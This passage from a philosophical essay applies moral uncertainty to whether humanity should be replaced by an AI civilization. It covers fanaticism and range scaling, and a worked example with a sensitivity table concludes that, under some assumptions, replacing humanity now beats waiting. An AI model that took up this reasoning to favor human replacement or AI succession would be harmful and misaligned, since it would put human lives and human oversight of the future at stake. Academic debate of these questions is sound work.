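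The result also holds with finite values. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a theory on which a lie is permissible only if it does at least as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If killing is at least as serious as lying, a one in a million credence in this theory is enough to outweigh the 10³⁶ lives lost in a year's delay. A successionist whose argument relies on enormous numbers has no obvious reason to reject numbers larger than 10³⁶.

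MacAskill and colleagues argue that infinite stakes make the whole method fail, because people should also give some credence to theories on which it is infinitely wrong *not* to save lives, and then no option has a definite score. They note that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since there is some tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They suggest, among other things, that an absolutist theory only ranks options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. A tiny credence in it would then no longer settle every decision.

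Fanaticism is a serious objection to letting a one in a billion credence in the total view decide humanity's future. The objection is weaker for someone with 30% credence in that view, since acting on a 30% chance of disaster is not fanatical. She can still object that the total view overrides the views that have the other 70% of her credence. Ignoring very small probabilities would not help her, but using a different scale to compare value across moral views might.

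### A case in which waiting loses

Even on a scale that favors the rights view, waiting can be the worse choice. Suppose a woman has 95% credence in the total view and 5% in the rights view. She is also 95% sure that an AI civilization would be good, with the same values of 2, 0 and 1 as before. She can support either replacing humanity now or waiting 50 years. The background risk is 0.07% a year, and replacement would end it. There is a 50% chance that decisive evidence about AI arrives during the wait, and a 20% chance that later people never use the option, whatever they learn.

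On the total view, she calculates as follows:

1. Replacing humanity now is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.
2. If later people use the option, the result is worth 1.95 with decisive evidence and 1.9 without it, or 1.925 on average.
3. If they never use it, the result is worth 1. Including this possibility gives 0.8 × 1.925 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.74.
4. Humanity has a 96.6% chance of surviving the 50 years, so waiting is worth 0.966 × 1.74 = 1.68.
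5. Waiting therefore loses 1.9 − 1.68 = 0.22.

On the rights view, range scaling makes replacement 2 points worse than waiting, because the total view's scores run from 0 to 2. Her 5% credence in the rights view adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 in favor of waiting. Her 95% credence in the total view adds 0.95 × 0.22 = 0.21 in favor of replacing humanity now, so she should support replacement. She should wait only if her credence in the rights view is above about 10%.

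That limit assumes later people would create the AI civilization without wronging anyone. If they would violate rights just as she would, and their violations count as much as hers, the limit is about 31%.

Galaxies lost over 50 years subtract only about 0.00000002 from the result. The chance that nobody uses the option subtracts 0.185 and background risk subtracts 0.06, while the evidence adds only 0.025.

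The table varies one or two of her assumptions at a time. It also includes the case where a potential life counts as much as a wronged person, and there the verdict depends only on the total view.

| What changes | Verdict with range scaling | Verdict if a life counts the same | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Replace now | Replace now | Waiting loses 0.22 on the total view, too much for 5% credence in rights to outweigh |
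| Credence in rights is 20%, not 5% | Wait | Replace now | With range scaling, 0.40 in favor of waiting outweighs 0.18 against it |
| Confidence in AI is 60%, not 95% | Wait | Wait | Waiting is worth 1.27 on the total view and replacing now 1.2, so both views agree |
| Background risk is 0.013% a year, not 0.07% | Replace now | Replace now | Later people may still never use the option, so waiting loses 0.17 |
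| Decisive evidence is certain to arrive | Replace now | Replace now | Evidence is worth little to someone 95% sure, so waiting loses 0.20 |
| Later people are certain to use the option | Wait | Replace now | The loss falls to 0.04, which 5% credence in rights outweighs with range scaling |
| Later people are certain to use the option, and background risk is 0.013% | Wait | Wait | Waiting is worth 1.91 on the total view and replacing now 1.9, so both views agree |
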